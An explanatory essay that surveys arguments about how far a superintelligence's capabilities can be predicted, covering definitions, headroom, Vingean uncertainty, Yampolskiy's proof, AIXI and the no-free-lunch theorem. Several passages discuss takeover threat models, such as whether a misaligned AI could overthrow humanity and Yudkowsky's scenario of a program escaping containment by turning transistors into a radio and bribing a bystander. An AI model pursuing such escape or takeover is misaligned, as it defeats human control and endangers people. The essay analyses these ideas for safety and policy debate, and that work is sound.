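# Why the capabilities of a superintelligence are hard to predict from first principles

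## What is being predicted, and how views differ

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, so nobody can test whether one could, say, cure ageing or defeat every army. Many people instead reason from first principles, starting with a definition of intelligence or a result in mathematics or physics and inferring what a system could do. Some conclude that it could do almost anything, while others conclude that slow experiments, scarce data and human institutions would limit it much as they limit everyone else.

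### What counts as a superintelligence

The idea goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human ability would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and many later writers start from this definition.

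Bostrom's wording leaves open how much "greatly" is and which humans set the standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives rough numbers for both. A superintelligence, by its definition, must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must finish in a year or less. Thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 person-years over that decade, about what a whole research field or a very large company could. The system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it must outperform the experts on virtually all tasks, which excludes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

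The imaginary experts get only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without a cut-off, they could spend their ten years building a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever count as better than people.

All these definitions compare a machine with people, so they set a minimum level of capability but don't specify how far above it a superintelligence would be. Suppose thirty thousand experts with the tools of 2010 could not cure ageing in ten years. A machine could then meet DeepMind's definition by getting further than they did, and still not cure ageing. A claim that a superintelligence could do some particular thing therefore needs a separate argument.

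### Thinking well and getting things done

Predictions about a superintelligence can concern its *cognitive capability*, meaning how well it solves problems that people can pose and answer as information, or its *real-world effectiveness*, meaning how much it changes outcomes outside the computer, given its resources, its access and the reactions of others. For example, working out why a neighbour's roof leaks takes cognitive capability, but stopping the leak also takes tiles, a ladder, a dry day and the neighbour's consent. If everyone is waiting for a dry day, the weather is the *bottleneck*, meaning the input other than intelligence that sets the pace. A cleverer person can get round some bottlenecks, perhaps by using a tarpaulin or persuading the neighbour. Much of the dispute over superintelligence is about how far greater intelligence can overcome such bottlenecks.

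Common definitions of intelligence blur it with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and being told that this would make the leaders of the most powerful states the most intelligent people in the world. By that standard, Patel adds, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick, by contrast, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. These examples show that intelligence and power don't always go together among humans. They are weaker evidence about a system far outside the human range, since nobody has observed one.

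How much an argument has to prove also depends on how it defines intelligence. If intelligence means achieving goals, a superintelligence achieves its goals by definition, and the open question is whether one can exist. If it means solving problems on paper, a superintelligence is much easier to imagine, but it is unclear what its solutions would change. An argument that starts with the second definition and ends with the first has left out the hard part, which is showing that solving problems on paper would let a system achieve its goals.

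### Headroom

*Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, because a child can learn to play it perfectly. Calling a fair coin has none either. Chess turned out to have a lot, and programs now beat every human player. For most tasks that worry or excite people, such as designing drugs or winning a war, nobody knows what the best possible performance is, so nobody can say directly how much headroom there is.

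The usual indirect argument is based on where human ability came from. Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of a 2011 e-book, describes the human level of intelligence as an accident of evolution. Neurons fire slowly, and a skull has to fit through a birth canal, but neither constraint applies to a computer. Genewein and colleagues add advantages that only digital systems have. An AI system can run faster on better hardware, copy itself along with everything it has learned, and share experience among its copies at high speed. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted.

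The size of the skull limits the human brain, which is a good reason to think that minds better than human ones are possible. It is a weaker guide to how well such a mind would do at any single task. Greater intelligence helps in chess, but even a mind without the skull's limits would predict a fair coin toss correctly only half the time. Views differ first on which tasks are like chess and which are like the coin toss.

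Another approach is to measure existing AI systems and extend the trends. Genewein and colleagues describe this *extrapolation* as approaching superintelligence from below, and they warn that a superintelligence may be very different from anything the trends project. They also approach it from above, using a mathematical agent called AIXI. Theorists have proved that no other agent does better on average across all the tasks a computer could simulate, when simpler tasks count for more. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly, so it serves only as an upper limit. Any superintelligence that people could build would fall between today's systems and that limit, but the proof does not show where.

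### Vast headroom, and a contest that is not close

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most forceful case that a superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that it would crush humanity in a conflict and that "the contest wouldn't even be close". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president.

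The book's online supplement, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, rejects the idea that intelligence is a fluid one simply pumps out of the ground, a view critics sometimes attribute to the book. It agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that capabilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus. But it argues that there is no reason to expect AI to plateau near the human range, since brains have limitations that machines lack. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet there is a clear qualitative gap between chimpanzees and people, and the supplement argues that a similar gap could open between people and machines.

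The supplement says "could", while the book says "would" about the outcome of a conflict. The book's claim requires a further premise, that the gap would be wide enough to outweigh everything humans start with, including their numbers, their weapons and their control of the power supply. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to foresee how events would unfold. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), they think only that one prediction is easy, that people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default.

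### Power lies mostly outside the machine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the word "intelligence" has misled the discussion. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity. They propose to split intelligence into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025), where power is the ability to modify one's environment. Humans have become much more powerful by making better tools, while their brains have stayed much the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with its help. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter of the same name, they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They also argue that many limits on an AI system's power are external, so the system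 cannot remove them by improving its own design.

Their view of headroom follows the same line. Chess, they say, is unusual, and there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks on which human limitations matter so much that AI can race past people. They name two tasks on which they expect it not to:

- forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, where they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools
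- persuading people to act against their own self-interest

For forecasting, the reason they give is *irreducible error*, the error that remains in any forecast because events are partly random. Extra computation helps win chess games because there are always more moves to examine. They think forecasting has a simpler structure, and that a well-trained team with modest software already gets nearly all the accuracy the available data allow. Researchers have since tested both forecasting and persuasion.

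Scott Alexander, writing in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objected that human evolution did not select for the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so it would be strange if people had reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had always meant trained people with polls and software, not unaided people, and that they expect the limit on forecasting accuracy to move as data improve.

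Both sides can be right. A brain that evolved on the savannah may be far from the limit of forecasting ability while a modern forecasting team is close to it, though only measurement can settle whether the team is. The prediction's restriction to "simple" tools also matters. If the team could use the best AI available, AI could hardly beat it, and the prediction would be nearly empty. If the team has only simple tools, the prediction could prove false.

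They do not claim that AI progress will stop at the world they describe. They do not try to describe what lies beyond it, because they say that would be like trying to predict electricity or computers at the dawn of the first Industrial Revolution. They also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves.

### Specific capabilities as an open question

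Genewein and colleagues agree with Yudkowsky and Soares in expecting no natural limit on intelligence near the human level, and with Narayanan and Kapoor in denying that intelligence brings unlimited power. They write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and list limits from physics, logic and the theory of computation that would bind any machine. Unlike both camps, they add that these limits do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do certain concrete things, such as cure ageing, simulate a full human brain, or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times.

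General limits rule out some capabilities without settling which of the rest a superintelligence would have. The speed of light limits how fast a machine can send signals, for example, but doesn't determine whether it could cure ageing. The capabilities people most want to know about are among the many that the known limits allow and nobody has explored. DeepMind researchers similarly discuss practical bottlenecks that might slow progress towards superintelligence and what might offset each one, but leave the size of the effect as a research question.

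Their position is the easiest of these to defend, partly because it commits them to the least. It still implies that a confident claim in either direction about, say, ageing goes beyond what the general arguments can support, and that anyone who makes one should be able to point to evidence about biology.

### Why the answer matters

As of December 2026, AI systems have proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and have moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues cite both results but still find today's models weak at continual learning and robust planning. The economist Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, judged in 2026 that machines had become smarter than people, but noted that daily life and employment had changed little.

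The argument about catastrophic risk depends partly on how much a superintelligence could do. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, threatens humanity's survival only if it can get its way against resistance. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether such an AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book does not settle. The answer affects what a government should do. If a sufficiently large lead in intelligence wins any contest, defences built in advance are of little use, and the remaining option is to prevent anyone from building the machine. If outside bottlenecks limit what intelligence can achieve, hardening the likely targets is worth the money. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for such resilience, and against emergency powers, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*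 (2026). Evidence against near-omnipotence is only partly reassuring, however, because a machine could fall far short of curing ageing or rearranging matter at will and still do terrible damage.

The evidence comes from very different sources. Conceptual arguments address whether anyone can foresee the actions of a smarter agent, and whether intelligence is a single quantity with a maximum. Mathematics and physics set limits that hold for every machine. Chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow exponentially, show how quickly some predictions fail. The history of science includes cases in which reasoning replaced experiment and cases in which it could not. Chess games between unequal players show how large a material handicap skill can overcome. Comparisons with apes and historical conquests are vivid but hard to interpret. Economists have modeled growth in a world where machines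 do the research, and controlled trials compare people working with and without AI. Anyone can now also check earlier forecasts about AI against what happened.

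## Predicting the actions of a smarter agent

Some people hold that nobody can say anything about what a superintelligence would do, and others are sure that it would win any conflict. Both groups use the same argument, usually illustrated with chess.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first met the problem while trying to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky later restated the lesson as a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, which appears in *Vinge's Law*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the point to forecasting. Science-fiction writers who tried to work out where technology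 was heading "felt an opaque wall across the future", which Vinge placed at the arrival of minds greater than human ones.

If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making whatever move you predicted it would make in your position. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states more generally that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

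In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky described a school of thought that goes much further, concluding that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky does not accept that conclusion, and the chess example shows why.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable win

Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its next move, but they knew it would choose moves in order to win and had good reason to think it would often succeed. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses its title as the name for the general pattern, in which we become less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about their result as the agent gets smarter than us.

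A novice can predict that Deep Blue will win a chess game without being able to predict its moves, even though forecasts of an outcome normally come from forecasts of the steps. Suppose the novice assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. With 20 legal moves and no idea which is best, the novice can give each one 5 per cent. Now imagine a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using the novice's probabilities. The novice assigns the same probabilities to both programs' moves on any single turn, but over a whole game expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

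When Deep Blue plays a move that the novice thought unlikely, the novice should expect to lose sooner, because the program compared that move with the obvious ones and rated it higher. An unlikely move by RandomBlue, however, is probably a blunder.

In the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive. One reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader replied that you can work out that the ball will end up in the hole if you know its chance of going left or right at each bumper, but knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's chess moves doesn't tell you who will win unless you also know that he is trying to win.

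Yudkowsky also says you must know that the friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the city. The last condition concerns the city as well as the friend.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned Vinge's point into a formal claim. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. The proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable in this sense takes four steps:

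1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The second step works only if the person can predict *all* the decisions. When Deep Blue's king is in check and it has only one legal reply, any beginner can predict its move, but this doesn't make the beginner better at chess. The same is true of the many positions where the best move is obvious. So the argument rules out a person who predicts every decision, but leaves open whether people could predict nine in ten.

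The third step leaves out time and equipment. A reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle pointed out that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at its exact moves without becoming a great chess player. (Arbital's entry allows for this by limiting the principle to prediction without machine aid.) If a program examines 100 million positions a second, a person who checks one position a second needs more than three years to follow one second of its work. A second computer running the same program would be much quicker, but somebody must already have built the program. Simulation is therefore an exception to the proof, but it is little use to anyone who wants to know now what a future superintelligence could do.

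How much extra time would help people predict a superintelligence's actions depends on what kind of superintelligence it is. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in some deeper way. Given enough time, people could work out what a weakly superhuman mind would do. With a strongly superhuman mind, they might be able to follow each step of the calculation and still not see why the answer was a good one. Vinge compared this to a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might never arrive at a human insight.

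Knowing a smarter agent's goal is a third way to predict its overall behaviour without being equally intelligent, as with the drive to the airport. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it is about individual actions, and Yampolskiy accepts that we can often predict overall behaviour without knowing the steps.

Yampolskiy later co-wrote *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), which lists dozens of impossibility theorems and marks this one as not rigorous, with the note "definition of superhuman?" They observe that the proof relies on a definition it never states and does not rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but good enough. They ask how much predictability "short of perfection" is sufficient.

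Yampolskiy's proof doesn't show how often a machine will depart from our predictions, because its conclusion is the same whether that happens once in a thousand decisions or every time. Counting the surprises wouldn't show how much they matter either, since a single unforeseen move can win a game. Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing what happened. He proposes as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but he doesn't derive the rule, and applying it would require a scale for measuring that gap.

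In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind quantify a different kind of unpredictability. They study what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new setting from its behaviour in an old one. They assume that the observer can see what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent correctly understands what its actions do in the old setting. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and its owners want to use it on patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to a particular level.

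In the old data, 40 per cent of patients already had the new blood pressure. All of them did well on B and half did well on A, which puts B ahead by 20 percentage points across the whole population. The observer doesn't know what the AI believes would happen to the other 60 per cent at the new blood pressure, and they could move the comparison by up to 60 points either way. The AI might therefore think B is anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better. Without any data the range would be 100 points worse to 100 points better, so the observer has learned something, but not enough to rule out either treatment. If the observer and the AI know only that the setting will change, and not how, past behaviour rules out no decision.

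None of this depends on the AI being intelligent. The range would be just as wide for an agent less intelligent than the observer, so surprising behaviour is poor evidence of superior intelligence.

### Noughts and crosses, chess and roulette

Vingean uncertainty about a smarter agent's actions comes with a confident prediction about the outcome. People rely on that prediction when they argue that a superintelligence would get its way. Three games show where the confidence comes from. In each, your opponent is vastly more intelligent than you and wants to win.

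If you know the basic strategy for noughts and crosses, you can draw against a smarter opponent, because the game is too simple for extra intelligence to help. You may even be able to guess your opponent's moves, because you know which ones are sound. Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty says that such uncertainty may break down in a domain that is extremely simple and closed.

A human who plays chess against the leading program will almost certainly lose. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the program's rating at about 3700 and the human record at 2882, a gap that implies odds of roughly 100 to 1 in the program's favor even against the best human player. But the strongest programs mostly draw with one another, so a far more intelligent player might have little advantage over them.

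A superintelligence would do no better than a human at roulette if the wheel is fair and players bet before the spin. On a wheel with a single zero, a bet on a number, or on red or black, loses about 2.7 per cent of the stake on average, whoever places it. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, similarly argues that no intelligence can be very skilled at predicting the exact course of chaotic systems.

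The opponent and its goal are the same in all three games, but the results are a draw, a defeat and nothing in particular. So knowing that an opponent is much smarter than you and wants to win isn't enough to predict the outcome. You also have to know that the game rewards skill. We know this about chess because people have played it for centuries and the better players keep winning. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Kasparov's record against ordinary masters is what justifies betting on him in the next game. There is no comparable record of anyone curing ageing or overthrowing a government by intelligence alone.

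The agent must also have what it needs to act. This condition is easy to overlook in chess, because the rules give both sides the same pieces and an equal number of turns. It is easier to see in the drive to the airport. Your friend may be a superb driver who knows every street, but you will miss the flight if the car has no petrol.

People who make predictions about superintelligence often assume that an action is practical and that the machine could obtain the means to carry it out. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Nick Bostrom rejects the idea that everything after the arrival of superintelligence is unpredictable, and predicts fairly confidently that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He may be right, but he assumes that such travel is practical and that the machine could obtain the means, and both assumptions are in dispute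 when people ask how much a superintelligence could do.

Prediction is harder still when a smarter agent deals with people, who, unlike the rules of chess, change in response to it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people who expect a system to predict them may adapt to the prediction itself, and that deploying capable AI widely creates strategic situations for which no past data exist. Besides people being unable to foresee the agent's moves, the agent itself may have trouble predicting how people will act.

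### The real world as a rich domain

Yudkowsky replies to the example of noughts and crosses that nobody plays it in a sealed universe. In his deliberately silly scenario, a program that can only draw on the board might find a way to make its own transistors act as a radio, get on to the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. An agent may be uncontainable in only some domains. For example, a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

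Whether we can contain an agent in this sense depends on how *rich* the domain is. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and its known workings don't let us easily prove that some result is out of reach. It ranks examples by richness, from abstract noughts and crosses, through abstract chess and Go, up to the real world. Noughts and crosses between physical players ranks above abstract Go, because a physical player can do things that are not moves. The radio even has a precedent on the same page, which describes an evolutionary algorithm, certainly no superintelligence, that produced a clock circuit by making transistors work as a radio.

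I think this reply succeeds against anyone who would call the world a big game of noughts and crosses.

A domain's richness is weaker support for the claim that a superintelligence would get whatever it wanted. A long list of possible strategies need not include one that works. Inventors have proposed many designs for perpetual-motion machines, and all of them fail for the same reason. A player at a real roulette table could bribe the croupier or tamper with the wheel, but only if the croupier takes bribes or the wheel is within reach. And if a domain counts as rich partly because nobody can easily prove that a goal is impossible, its richness alone can't show that the goal is achievable.

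A sceptic who says "I can't see how a machine could do that" has considered only the strategies a human can think of. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the 10th century predicting how people in the 20th century would cool a house. They might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. They wouldn't think of an air conditioner, and they wouldn't expect one to work even if they saw the blueprint, because they wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature. A superintelligence might likewise have strategies that we wouldn't expect to work even after seeing them.

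A sceptic doesn't have to list the options, however, if a general law excludes all of them. The same page uses the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. We understand chemistry well enough to rule this out for any agent, however smart, without checking individual recipes. People who expect a superintelligence to succeed have an easier task in one respect, since they need only one route that works. Nobody has yet found either a law that rules out curing ageing or a route that would achieve it.

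## Whether intelligence is a single quantity with a maximum

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount. In the essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler", and extrapolated the trend. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes both and objects that equal steps are meaningful only if intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Even if it can, a forecaster also has to know whether the scale has a maximum and how far humans are from it.

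### A score for any agent

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected about 70 expert definitions of intelligence and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this definition as a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007).

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. One of their examples is a game in which somebody tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter think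 that almost any test, puzzle or game fits this form. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including those with random events such as coin tosses.
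- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only admit environments where this total can't exceed 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A trillion random digits have high complexity because there is almost never a shorter way to write them down.
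- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum over all the environments, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best bet. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. The weights similarly give higher scores to agents that bet on simple patterns.

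Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It plays chess superbly, but chess counts for little because its rules take many bits to describe, and the program is useless at everything else. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for signals from human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well.

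### AIXI and the choice of weights

Under this definition, intelligence is a single quantity with a maximum. AIXI, the mathematical agent that DeepMind researchers use as an upper limit on superintelligence, gets the highest score. At each turn, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, weights each one by $2^{-K}$ and the evidence, calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, and takes the first step of the best one. It scores highest because it maximises the same weighted sum that defines the score.

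No computer can run AIXI, because no computer can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a given string, you would have to rule out every shorter program. But some programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all, so you can't be sure that a shorter program that is still running won't eventually print the string. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computation, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to make steady gains.

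An agent with the top score can still fail at some tasks. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. A player who says "Yes" wins the note. Any sensible player will be saying "Yes" by the 13th note, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might survive. AIXI does best only on average, and a specialised algorithm can beat it on a particular benchmark.

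The average depends on the weights, which depend on the language the programs are written in. (Strictly, the choice is of a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.) Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program, the length of a translator, which hardly matters for a very long string. But each added bit halves a weight in the intelligence score, so switching languages can change the weights a lot. Legg and Hutter admitted that this could change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided the language was simple.

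In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how large the effect can be. If AIXI's first action is to go left, for example, they can construct an environment in which going left earns nothing for ever and any other first move earns the maximum for ever. They can then choose a language in which this environment has such a short description that it carries 99 per cent of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99. A program that does nothing can also score close to the maximum if the language is chosen to favour it. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

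Nobody would choose these languages in practice. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural but also report that nobody has found a principled way to say which languages are natural. One researcher tried to derive an answer from how easily different machines can simulate one another, but the mathematics had no solution. So the measure has a definite maximum only after someone chooses the weights, which means deciding which environments matter. I think this is a bigger problem for forecasters than being unable to compute the score, because an approximate score would be good enough for most purposes if people agreed on what it was approximating.

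### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Some critics argue that general intelligence is impossible however problems are weighted. They cite the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in the 1990s, and Wolpert's version for learning. The theorem states that all algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight.

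Suppose you see whether a neighbour's light is on at midnight on Monday and Tuesday, and have to guess about Wednesday. There are eight possible patterns for the three nights. If all eight are equally likely, the light is as likely to be on as off on Wednesday, whatever you saw on Monday and Tuesday. The rule "same as last night" is right in four of the eight patterns, and so are "opposite of last night" and every other rule.

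Scientists often choose between methods by testing them on data they have held back and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that keeping the worst one would work equally well on average over all possible problems. The usual practice therefore relies on an assumption about what the world is like, and Wolpert says that nobody has managed to state this assumption formally.

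*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition for the version of the theorem in which all problems in a set are equally likely. The set must contain every reshuffling of every problem in it. If it includes the light being on, on and off, it must also include on, off and on. But if you shuffle the pixels of a photograph of a cat, you almost never get another photograph of anything. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

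The theorem rules out an algorithm that beats all others on every conceivable problem, and it rules out proving that one algorithm is better than another without assuming anything about the problems. It doesn't rule out a machine that beats people at every task anybody cares about, because those tasks are a tiny and highly patterned share of the conceivable ones. The theorem also applies to human brains, so it gives them no special advantage. Legg and Hutter replied to critics that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because its weights are not uniform.

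Wolpert thinks people often dismiss the theorem too quickly. Knowing that real problems aren't uniformly distributed doesn't tell you which algorithm to use, because performance depends on how well the algorithm matches the problems it meets. How many kinds of problem a single system can match is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real data are disproportionately simple and that neural networks are biased towards simplicity too. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, and that even untrained language models with random settings favoured simple sequences. This is evidence that one learner can learn in many areas, but it doesn't show how well it would do in each compared with a specialist.

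### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck" at it because we can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

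Hassabis thinks LeCun confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he says a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He also finds it amazing that people invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

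LeCun and three colleagues set out the case at length the next year in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They use the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. He is superb compared with other people but not compared with computers, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially hard. They think we call him good at chess only because we judge by human standards.

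They reply to Hassabis that people are neither universal nor general in his sense. Even if a brain could compute anything given unlimited time and memory, real brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots", they write. They also use the no-free-lunch theorem against general AI, arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. They propose replacing the goal of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

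Goldfeder and colleagues are right that Hassabis's point is a weak guide to what anyone will achieve, because "enough time" could be longer than the age of the universe. A person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, but that is no help in a real game. Their argument from finite energy is less convincing, because nobody wants a machine that is good at infinitely many tasks. Most of the problems that people can't handle have no pattern to find, and failing at them does no harm.

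The disagreement matters less for superintelligence than it might seem. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that one system could match a specialist if it contained specialists and sent each task to the right one. A DeepMind-style superintelligence, which may be a collection of millions of copies, could be built this way. If even Carlsen is bad at chess, people may be bad at many other things without knowing it, which suggests that machines have more room to surpass us. LeCun doubts that superintelligent machines would want to dominate people, but his argument about chess gives no reason to think they would be only slightly better than us.

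### A rounder ball or a taller tower

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring AI capabilities, thinks there may be much less headroom. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. If two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

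In March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet called intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, he said, further improvements are marginal.

How much a bound on learning limits a superintelligence depends on how close people already are to the maximum. From the same experience, a perfect learner would gain only a quarter more skill than people do if they already gain 80 per cent of what is possible, but a hundred times as much if they gain 1 per cent. Theory supports Chollet's claim that a bound exists. Genewein and colleagues explain that the prediction method inside AIXI makes the fewest mistakes possible on average, for a given choice of weights, so there is a limit to what any system can learn from a given amount of data. But nobody has measured how close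 people are to that limit.

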